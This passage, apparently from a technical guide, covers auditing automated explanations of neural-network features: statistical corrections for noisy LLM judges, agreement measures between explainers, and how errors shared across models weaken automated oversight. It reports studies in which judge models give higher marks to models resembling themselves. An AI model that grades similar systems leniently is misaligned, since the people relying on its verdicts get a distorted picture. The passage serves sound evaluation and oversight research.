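Rogan–Gladen does worse than ignoring the judge because it divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.49 here, and this roughly doubles the noise in the numerator. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, Rogan–Gladen is always less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect.

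They also tested the corrections on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They took three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, and treated a random 10% of the votes as the human labels. Across 1,000 random splits, 90% intervals from the judge alone never contained the true result for three of the six combinations of judge and pair. For another combination, the intervals almost always contained the true result because the judge's errors happened to cancel out.

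PPI++ intervals contained the true result about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. The 40 to 50 human votes alone would give intervals of 23 to 26 points by the ordinary binomial formula, so these judges seem to have added no precision. The correction made the results reliable, but a team with judges this weak could have counted only the human votes.

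A judge's sensitivity and specificity can vary with the model being judged, even though they look like fixed properties of the judge. An auditor comparing two explainers can therefore go wrong by measuring them on the first and reusing them in the Rogan–Gladen correction for the second. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measures judges by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. In one of the case study's comparisons, reusing labels led to the confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

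The same thing could easily happen with explainers. Suppose a second explainer gets 20% of its explanations wrong, compared with 17% for the first, but its mistakes are more plausible, so the judge catches only 30% of them. The judge then flags 8.9% of the second collection. Applying the first explainer's correction gives an estimated error rate of 10.7%, which makes the worse explainer look much better. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the labels should not be shared, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe.

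### Sampling inputs for a single explanation

So far, the calculations have taken human verdicts as given. But a unit can respond to thousands of inputs, and a reviewer judging its explanation can look at only a few. Human studies usually show people the inputs that activate the unit most and ask whether the explanation fits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Top Activations* that this measures only recall. An explanation that is far too broad can therefore pass.

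They instead estimate the correlation between the neuron's activations and the concept's presence across a whole dataset. This measure did best in their earlier tests with known answers. Paying three people to label all 50,000 images in their dataset would cost about $600 per explanation, so they developed two ways to use fewer labels.

The first addresses the rarity of most concepts. If one image in a thousand contains a lizard, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none. The team therefore draws images that should affect the correlation most. If ā and c̄ are the activation and the presence of the concept, each measured in standard deviations from its average, the ideal chance of selecting an image x is

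q*(x) ∝ |ā(x) · c̄(x)|

The value of c̄ is unknown until people label the images, so it is estimated with SigLIP, a model that matches images to text. Selection follows this estimate 80% of the time and uses ordinary random sampling the other 20%. Each label then gets a weight of p/q, where p is the image's chance of selection under ordinary random sampling and q is its actual chance. This is the same correction used for an oversampled stratum. Because of the random 20%, q is always at least p/5, so no weight exceeds 5.

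This cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, but the gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. With 180 images, the average error of the estimated correlation fell from 68% to 9% of the true value for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. For those it could barely recognise, the error stayed at about 27%. A version for text would need a language model in place of SigLIP, and would probably reduce the sample size least for concepts that the model recognises poorly.

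The second technique deals with careless or confused raters. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, raters were wrong about 23% of the time. For a rare concept, a majority vote then produces many false positives. The team applies Bayes' rule instead. If π is the probability, before any ratings, that the concept is present, then after y yes votes and z no votes it becomes

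π · 0.77^y · 0.23^z / (π · 0.77^y · 0.23^z + (1 − π) · 0.23^y · 0.77^z)

If the prior probability π that a concept is present in an image is 0.05, two yes votes out of three raise the probability to only 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. Three yes votes out of three raise it to 66%. π can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP. This technique cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three.

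Together, the two cut the cost of evaluation about 40-fold. The main study tested five explainers on 100 neurons from each of two image models for $2,160 instead of roughly $90,000. The 40-fold saving is an estimate. An earlier version of the work, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), estimated a 150-fold saving after a trial with five neurons, in which raters were wrong only 13% of the time.

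The table gives each explainer's average correlation over the two models, with π from SigLIP and with the same π for every image.

| Explainer | π from SigLIP | Same π for every image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.113 | 0.072 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.104 | 0.085 |

Linear Explanations came first either way, probably because it is the only one of the five designed to fit the whole range of activations. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use language models to write descriptions from highly activating images, did no better than the simpler methods, and their descriptions were often too specific. The team thinks such methods might do better on SAE features, which usually have a single meaning.

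Linear Explanations' lead is less certain than it appears in the first column. The version in the study uses SigLIP to choose its explanations, so taking π from SigLIP may raise its score when both make the same errors. When every image has the same π, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is no longer statistically significant on either model.

More careful raters would also help. In the main study, the paid raters' agreement was 0.19 for one model and 0.27 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 on the images from a smaller trial. In that trial, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 paid ratings per explanation. Combining SigLIP with human ratings worked best for 100 to 1,000 ratings, and human ratings alone worked best above 1,000.

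## What disagreement between explainers reveals

Human labels remain expensive, but a second or third explanation from a language model can cost a fraction of a cent. An auditor can therefore have several explainers describe the same unit, measure how far the descriptions agree, and read the units where they differ most. If one explainer describes a feature as misspellings and another as legal contracts, the auditor can tell that at least one description is wrong or incomplete without knowing the right answer. Kim and colleagues borrow the idea from qualitative research, where several people interpret the same material separately and compare their results. Their system, DECODE, has explanations from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for each of its 16,384 features.

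An auditor learns less from agreement between explainers than from disagreement. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared descriptions by Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite of features that respond to the same content in English and Russian. The descriptions nearly matched. For one feature both models wrote "diseases and conditions", and for another Claude wrote "political leaders" and Gemini "political leaders or figures". Yet such features often failed to activate on the same content in other languages or scripts, and neither model's descriptions indicated this. An auditor who read only the units with conflicting descriptions would skip these features. Voting has the same problem. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a panel of judges that is unanimously wrong has the same disagreement score, zero, as one that is unanimously right.

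### Measuring agreement

The quickest way to measure disagreement between explainers is to take the cosine similarity between their explanations' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their wording. The score is hard to interpret without reference points. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini described features from the same ten examples, and their explanations had an average similarity of 0.853 on Pythia and 0.841 on Apertus. Paraphrases of a single explanation averaged 0.942 and 0.949, respectively. Differences in wording alone may therefore explain about a third of the gap between the explainers' scores and a perfect 1.

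The lower reference point depends on how vague the explainers are, and an auditor can find it by comparing explanations of unrelated features. *SAEExplainer* used a different embedding model to compare explanations of features with very different directions. The average similarity was 0.475 for Neuronpedia's default explanations, which GPT-4o mini wrote, and 0.406 for those by Claude Sonnet 4.5. One default explanation was "Technical terms related to web development and design", and another was "Technical terms related to databases and software development". Two explainers that both write this vaguely will seem to agree about any feature related to software.

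A second method compares the explanations' predictions. A scorer applies each explanation to the same held-out texts, and the auditor counts how often the predictions match. This method ignores differences in wording and can detect a small but important exception, such as when one explanation is "words starting with 'sta'" and the other is "words starting with 'sta', except 'state'". It can't detect mistakes that the scorer makes with both explanations.

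The raw count is misleading because most texts fit neither description. Suppose one description fits 50 texts out of 1,000, another fits 40, and only two texts fit both. The predictions match on 914 texts, but two unrelated descriptions would do equally well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed rate of agreement and C is the rate expected by chance. Here C = 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.914, which equals A, so κ is 0. If each description fitted 50 texts and 40 texts fitted both, A would be 0.98, C would be 0.905 and κ would be 0.79.

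Kappa also changes with the mix of texts, which is the main concern about it in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. If two descriptions are each correct on 90% of texts, whether or not the feature is active, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of texts. Kappa is then 0.64 if the feature is active in half the texts, but only 0.25 if it is active in 5% of them. Auditors should therefore compare kappas only between test sets with similar shares of activating texts.

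### DECODE's consensus score

A third method compares explanations phrase by phrase. DECODE splits each explanation into phrases and groups phrases with similar embeddings into clusters. If an explainer wrote p phrases about a feature, each has a weight of 1/p, so a wordy explainer counts no more than a brief one. With N explainers, of which E_k have a phrase in cluster k,

S_k = (E_k − 1)/(N − 1) × (total weight of the phrases in cluster k)

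consensus = (1/N) Σ S_k

A cluster with phrases from every explainer gets full credit, and one with phrases from a single explainer gets none.

Suppose three explainers describe a misspelling feature in two phrases each. All three mention informal writing, two mention online forums and one mentions misspelled words. Every phrase has a weight of 1/2. The informal writing cluster contributes 2/2 × 3/2 = 1.5, the online forums cluster contributes 1/2 × 1 = 0.5, and the phrase about misspelled words contributes 0. The consensus score is 2/3, even though the only correct phrase added nothing.

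Correct details can lower the score. If all three explainers write only "web development", the score is 1. If one adds a second phrase about the Dart language, the score falls to 0.83. The result also depends on how similar two phrases must be to share a cluster. A loose threshold could put Dart and web development together and hide the difference. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that consensus may reflect the explainers' shared biases, so they show reviewers automatic scores alongside the consensus.

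### Why explainers disagree

Explainers can disagree because one of them is wrong or because they worked from different evidence. In DECODE, Llama received 20 examples from across each feature's range of activations, while the GPT-4o mini and Gemini explanations came from Neuronpedia, which had given those models different inputs. The choice of examples can matter as much as the choice of explainer. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, explanations that the same model wrote from different text collections had an average similarity of 0.840 on Pythia and 0.824 on Apertus, slightly lower than the similarity between explanations that two models wrote from the same examples. An auditor can check for this cause by giving all the explainers the same examples and seeing whether they still disagree.

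Explainers sometimes disagree even though none of them is wrong. If a neuron responds to both cooking and chess, one explainer may describe the cooking and another the chess. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) criticises description methods for assuming that each neuron represents a single concept, and presents a method that gives a neuron several descriptions when needed.

Other features have no clear pattern to describe. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) asked five language models and a person to pick the odd one out from sets in which all but one text activated a given feature. Across 56 features, accuracy correlated at 0.58 to 0.91 between pairs of models, and at 0.64 to 0.84 between each model and the person. Features that were hard for one model therefore tended to be hard for the other models and the person. When explainers describe such a feature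 in very different ways, the problem is more likely to be in the SAE than in any of the explainers.

### Testing rival descriptions

The remaining causes are easier to separate by experiment. The auditor writes texts that fit one description but not the other, runs the model on them and checks whether the unit is active.

| Texts that fit only the first description | Texts that fit only the second | Likely explanation |
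|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | The second is wrong |
| Active | Active | The unit has several meanings, or one broader meaning |
| Inactive | Inactive | Both are wrong, or the unit needs both conditions at once |
| None possible | Inactive | The second is too broad |
| None possible | Active | The first is too narrow |
| None possible | None possible | Only the wording differs |

The "Hates" feature from *SAEExplainer* shows how such a test works. GPT-5 described the feature as responding to third-person singular verbs, while the paper's own explainer described film titles containing "Hates". A sentence with three invented titles of that kind produced an activation of 12.44. A sentence with the verbs "checks", "signs" and "sends" produced 0, which is strong evidence against GPT-5's description. The test doesn't fully confirm the explainer's description, because "Hates" and film titles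 always appeared together. The auditor would also need to try "She hates Mondays" and a list of films without the word.

The paper's test of the Dart feature has the same limitation. The sentence about Dart produced an activation of 135.54, but it also mentions a Flutter file and several programming terms. Removing these one at a time would show which of them affect the activation.

When explanations differ in detail, auditors need to test whether each one is too broad or too narrow. At successive stages of its training, the explainer in *SAEExplainer* described one feature as naval ships and their specifications, then as shipbuilding and naval history, and finally as the building and commissioning of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy. The share of texts written from each description that activated the feature rose from 0 to 0.8 to 1. These scores show that the first description is poor,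 but not that the last is complete, because a description that covered only a tenth of what the feature responds to could also score 1. Testing the feature on texts about American or Japanese shipyards would show whether the mention of the Royal Navy makes the last description too narrow.

A few texts on each side are usually enough. The Apertus SAE in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* has 65,536 features and allows an average of 160 to be active per token, so the average feature is active on about 0.24% of tokens. A random 32-token text would activate it at most 8% of the time, and three such texts would all activate it about once in 2,000 tries. Features that are active more often need more texts. *SAGE* (2025) automates this work with an agent that tests several explanations of a feature and refines them over multiple rounds.

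Simply trusting the stronger explainer is unreliable. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 21% of the texts written from GPT-4o mini's explanations activated the right feature, compared with 39% for GPT-5 and 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a layer of Gemma 2 27B, however, GPT-4o mini reached 38% and GPT-5 reached 35%.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Experiments like these settle one unit at a time. To estimate how often each explainer is wrong across a collection, an auditor can sort the explanations into categories, such as whether or not they describe a feature as being about spelling, and study the pattern of agreement between explainers. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can't show which of two explainers is better, or whether either is any good. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) note in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that two annotators who make the same mistake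 count as agreeing.

With three explainers, it is possible to estimate the accuracy of each, provided that their errors are independent given the truth. In the simplest case, there are two categories and explainer i is right with probability p_i whichever is the true one. Two explainers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

A_ij = p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j)

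Writing c_i for 2p_i − 1 turns this into 2A_ij − 1 = c_i c_j. Three pairs of explainers give three such equations, and solving them gives

c₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

Suppose explainers 1 and 2 agree on 82% of features, and each agrees with explainer 3 on 74%. Then c₁ and c₂ are 0.8 and c₃ is 0.6, so the first two explainers are right 90% of the time and the third 80%. The auditor also has to assume that the explainers do better than chance, because the same agreement rates would arise if they were right 10%, 10% and 20% of the time.

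Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the general method for patient records, where several doctors may report the same fact differently. It allows any number of categories and gives each annotator a separate error rate for each one. The algorithm starts from a guess at the true categories, such as the majority vote. It uses the guess to estimate everyone's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the results settle. The probability that an item belongs to category k is then proportional to

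π_k × Π_j θ_j(k, y_j)

where π_k is the share of items in category k and θ_j(k, y_j) is the probability that annotator j gives the answer y_j when the truth is k.

This can overturn a majority vote. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, a fifth of the items belong to category 1. Two annotators choose category 1 for an item and a third chooses category 2. The two products are

category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

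category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

so category 1 has a probability of only 11%. The first two annotators often choose it by mistake, for 40% and 30% of category 2 items, while the third misses only 10% of the items that really belong to it.

The method depends on explainers making independent mistakes, meaning that once the true category is fixed, a mistake by one does not make the same mistake by another more likely. This is doubtful for language models. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points out that they have overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts. Suppose explainers 1 and 2 are each right 80% of the time and always make the same mistakes, while explainer 3 is right 90% of the time and makes independent ones. The first two agree with each other on every feature and with the third on 74%. The formula then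 rates the first two as perfect and the third, which is actually the most accurate, as right only 74% of the time.

Without independence, agreement alone reveals nothing about how many explanations are wrong. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that any error rate from 0 to 100% is then compatible with the models' answers, because the models might give the same pattern of answers whatever the truth. Human checks can narrow the range. If the models flag a share w of the collection, catch at least a share a of the wrong explanations and accept at least a share b of the correct ones, the error rate θ satisfies

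(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a

Suppose an auditor flags an explanation when at least two of three models reject it, and 12% of the collection is flagged. If human checks show that this rule catches at least half of the wrong explanations and accepts at least 95% of the correct ones, the error rate is between 7.4% and 24%, however closely the models' mistakes are related. Recording which models rejected each explanation, not only how many, also helps. When Chen, Rambachan and Tamer used three models to label toxic text, calibrating each model separately gave a range about half as wide as using only the vote count.

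## Errors that different models share

Two checkers may accept the same explanation because it is right or because both have made the same mistake, and an auditor can't tell which from their verdicts alone. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement when both accept a false claim. Auditors can't find these errors by looking for disagreement between the two checkers. How common the errors are depends on how often each checker is wrong and how much their mistakes overlap.

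### The false-agreement rate

Consider only the false explanations in a collection. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of them that two checkers wrongly accept. If the errors are independent, both checkers accept a share p₁p₂. If the errors tend to fall on the same explanations, the share is larger by their covariance, which is their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. An error that happens at rate p has a standard deviation of √[p(1 − p)], so the false-agreement rate is

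FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose a million explanations include 100,000 false ones, and two checkers wrongly accept 10% and 5% of the false ones. If their errors are independent, both checkers accept 0.5% of the false explanations, or 500. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.26, that share rises by 0.26 × 0.3 × 0.218, or 1.7 percentage points, to 2.2%, or about 2,200 explanations.

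The better checker would let through 5,000 on its own. By disagreeing, the other checker exposes a share

C = 1 − FA / min(p₁, p₂)

of those errors.

| Correlation of errors | False explanations both accept | Better checker's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2,200 | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2,850 | 43% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5,000 | 0% |

If the checkers also accept nearly all the correct explanations, the 2,200 false ones make up only about one in 400 of those that pass. They would do little harm if they were scattered at random. But errors that two models share probably have a common cause, so they could be concentrated in a few topics, and 2,200 is enough to remove four whole topics of 500 units each from the search results.

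A less similar checker isn't always better, because it may be less accurate. If the auditor replaces the 5% checker with one that wrongly accepts 10%, the correlation has to fall to about 0.13 to keep the number of missed errors at 2,200.

### Fifteen models on five datasets

Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities for 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The five datasets covered simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about short passages, whether one text follows from another, and the sentiment of film reviews. Pairing the models on each dataset gave 498 combinations.

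The team obtained verdicts in two ways. They asked the model whether a claim was true and took its probability of answering yes. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers meant to distinguish true claims from false ones using the model's activations. A mass-mean probe uses the direction between the average activations for false and true claims, and a logistic probe uses logistic regression.

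With either type of probe, the two models in a pair both accepted about 9% of false claims on average. On every dataset, the rate was higher than independent errors would give, and disagreement between the probes exposed only about 40% of the better probe's errors. The models' yes-or-no outputs did worse. Both models accepted 13% to 15% of false claims, even after the team adjusted the outputs to accept as many claims as the probes did. The probes did better because they were more accurate, though their errors were at least as correlated as those of the outputs.

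Pairing models from different families had little effect.

| Probe | Pairing | Correlation of errors | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

This comparison is slightly unfair to mixed pairs, because two of the families contained only one model each, and both were weaker than average. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. The gain with mass-mean probes remained, but it was no longer statistically significant when the team compared only models of similar size. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. On the dataset of simple facts, the pair with the least correlated errors had a false-agreement rate of 4.9%, while the best pair had 0.6%.

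Using checkers from different model families might matter more when the checkers are accurate. The probes wrongly accepted around 20% of false claims, so much of their overlap would have happened by chance. If two checkers have the same error rate p, the chance that both accept a false claim is p² + ρp(1 − p). With ρ = 0.26, correlation accounts for about half of this total at p = 20% but 83% at p = 5%. In the example with 100,000 false explanations, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 removes 23% of the false agreements, compared with 9% in the mass-mean results. This assumes that accurate models from different families would also have a lower correlation, which may not be true.

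### A minimum that needs no labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues avoid this by pairing claims so that exactly one of each pair is true. One claim might be that 61 is smaller than 72, for example, and the other that it is larger. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two checkers both accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false. Therefore

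CF = share of pairs in which both checkers accept both claims ≤ FA

The team calls CF the consistency floor. Suppose two checkers both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those pairs they also both accept the true claim. The floor is then 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one checker accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which can't be distinguished from a correct answer without labels. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method can raise the floor using only unlabelled verdicts without making assumptions about which claims are true.

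For the adjusted outputs on three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and the floor was 2% to 11%. With probes, the floor sometimes accounted for only 5% of the false agreements, because training on both claims of each pair had made the probes' answers consistent. A low floor may therefore mean only that the checkers rarely contradict themselves.

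An auditor could adapt the method to explanations by pairing "this feature is active only on misspelled words" with "this feature is active on some correctly spelled words". Exactly one of these is true for any feature that is ever active on a word. Most explanations don't have an exact opposite. For example, "legal contracts only" and "promises of every kind" contradict each other, but both could be false. The number of pairs in which both claims are accepted is then still a valid minimum for the number of shared errors, but dividing it by the total number of pairs can overstate their rate, because some pairs contain two false claims.

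Even with perfect pairs, the floor would leave out some of the most damaging errors. Suppose two checkers mistake a feature that responds to misspellings for one that responds to informal writing. Both will accept the claim that it is active on correctly spelled words and reject the claim that it needs misspelled ones, so they will contradict neither themselves nor each other.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to pick out the false agreements among the claims that both probes accepted. A classifier trained on labelled examples ranked a false agreement above a true one 82% of the time on the dataset its examples came from, but only about 64% of the time on a new one. Adding the second model's activations didn't help. Probes trained only to separate true claims from false ones did better than the specialised classifier, at 90%, so developing a single, more accurate checker might be more useful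 than studying how two weaker ones fail together.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

Two models that guess at random and both get a four-option question wrong will choose the same wrong answer a third of the time. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a rate of about 60% among 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

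Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but accuracy had a larger effect. In the team's regression for HELM, raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation adds more than 13 percentage points to their agreement on errors, while sharing a company adds about two. Models from different companies can also make the same errors. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the team knew of no published connection between them.

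Random guessing is a weak baseline for measuring agreement between models, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Some of the agreement may therefore come from how people write exam questions, and wouldn't necessarily appear among models that check explanations.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA. It uses the formula for Cohen's kappa but defines observed and chance agreement differently. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement depends on how accurate the models are. If q₁ and q₂ are the average probabilities that they give to the correct answer, and every question has m options,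 then

chance agreement = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)/(m − 1)

Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would be expected to agree by chance at a rate of 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If they actually agree 80% of the time, CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. Two very accurate models therefore don't count as similar just because they are both usually right.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes on both benchmarks, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. The researchers don't know the cause. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may have changed, but an auditor can't assume that two new checkers will be more independent than the two old ones they replace.

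### Judges favour models like themselves

Shared mistakes also distort how models grade each other. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without giving the judges an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

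The experiment doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher marks, but it could, because a judge that would have made the same mistake will probably mark it as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. This inflated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones, which lost marks wherever they were right and the key was wrong.

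If an auditor asks a model to choose the best of several explainers' explanations, the model could easily favour the explainer most like itself. Simulation, detection and fuzzing are less exposed to this bias because they check the scorer's predictions against recorded activations. Kim and colleagues make a similar argument for DECODE, in which Llama 3.1 70B is one of the three explainers and also the scorer for all three. Some bias could still remain. If Llama uses "informal writing" to include misspelled text, it may interpret the phrase the same way when scoring, and the explanation will score well even though it misleads human readers.

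### Nine judges, two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether a larger panel of models solves the problem of shared mistakes. It used nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer.

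Kohli records a 1 for each item that a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each one it gets right, and then averages the correlation between these records over all 36 pairs of judges. If φ̄ is this average and k is the number of judges, the number of effective votes is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

This is Kish's design effect again, with judges in place of explanations from the same batch. On the main dataset φ̄ was 0.391, so n_eff = 9/4.13, or 2.18. The panel's average error is about as noisy as that of two independent judges. More judges of the same kind would barely help, because n_eff can't exceed 1/φ̄, about 2.6.

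On two related datasets, the nine-judge panel had 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes. Its majority vote was 0.2 points more accurate than the best single judge on the main dataset, but 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on the related ones. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

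Using the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes independent errors, was slightly less accurate than a simple majority vote on the main dataset.

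People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models share. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli found that the panel of models still had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli estimates 4.0 to 5.8 for panels of people, but people's answers also define what is correct here, which gives them an advantage.

### Do explanations have the same problem?

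These experiments used exam questions, factual claims and pairs of sentences, not explanations of units. Models may share a misconception about a famous person because they all learned it from the web, but the web contains little information about what a particular SAE feature does. That source of shared error is probably weaker for explanations. But explainers often receive the same activating examples, and a misleading set can lead all of them to wrong explanations.

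Studies in which models judge material in front of them are more relevant. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models identical packets of evidence on 300 real claims. In one procedure, two roles proposed findings with quotations from the evidence, and an auditor model judged whether each quotation supported the claim. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the verdicts more accurate or more independent of a single judge's verdicts.

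Using a different kind of model as a checker may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, the commercial model that Chen used to score explanations, which chooses between preset answers. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors in rating essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, three ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, when independent errors would give about 50%. For a similar model from Perplexity, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. The human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, in which case every judge would miss them. Audits of explanations could have the same problem if nobody tells the checkers how broad an explanation can be.

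DECODE provides more direct evidence, with three explainers from Meta, OpenAI and Google. One author, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, examined 233 features that experts had labelled and found 27 (12%) whose explanations omitted a pattern visible in the examples. The missing pattern was on the surface in 16 cases, such as a shared part of a word, and contextual in 11, such as topic or tone. Hard cases are overrepresented among the 233 features, so the 12% isn't an estimate for the whole SAE, but the result shows that models from three companies can all overlook a pattern that a person can see. One of the experts remarked that surface patterns were easier to overlook than meanings, so human reviewers may miss some of the same patterns.

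None of these results gives a value of ρ for explanations, so an auditor has to measure it. A random sample of human-checked explanations is enough for a rough figure. In the earlier example, reviewers found 68 false explanations among 400. If two checkers both accepted eight of the 68, the false-agreement rate is 12%, with a margin of about eight percentage points. The auditor can get more cases with less work by planting errors, making human-confirmed explanations too broad or too narrow and counting how many both checkers accept. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the auditor still needs the human-checked sample.

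### What a second model still catches

A second model is useful even when its errors correlate with the first model's, though less so than if they were independent. At ρ = 0.26, the second checker in the opening example still catches 2,800 errors that the better checker misses.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models review 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer errors than this mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, was no better than Opus at reviewing Opus's work.

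Some results look more favourable to mixed panels. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of AI agents' work, and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. These low figures may still be consistent with the correlations in other studies. If overlap means the cases both judges get wrong as a fraction of the cases either gets wrong, two judges that are each wrong 15% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.2, have an overlap of 19%.

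The judges differed in strictness. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. The false explanations that two checkers both accept can't outnumber those the stricter one accepts, so adding a strict checker limits false agreement even if the checkers' errors are correlated. However, people then have to read more correct explanations that the strict checker has rejected.

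### Different evidence

If shared errors come from the examples, no choice of models will remove them. Suppose misleading examples cause every checker to accept 3% of false explanations, and each checker also accepts 5% of the rest through independent mistakes. Each one then accepts 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05, or 7.9%. Out of 100,000 false explanations:

- two checkers with the same examples both accept about 3,240
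- ten checkers with the same examples all accept about 3,000
- one such checker, plus a much cruder test that uses unrelated evidence and wrongly passes 20%, accept about 1,570.

The errors of the two checkers with the same examples have a correlation of 0.36, although each model's own mistakes are independent of the other's. Correlated errors therefore do not prove that two models are alike. The shared examples may cause the correlation, in which case replacing one of the models would not help.

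The new evidence has to be of a different kind, because a fresh sample from the same text collection will have the same gaps as the old one. In van der Ben and colleagues' study, switching to a different collection changed the explanations slightly more than switching to a different explainer, so it may help at least as much. An auditor can also examine how the unit affects the model's output, or write texts that distinguish between two possible explanations.

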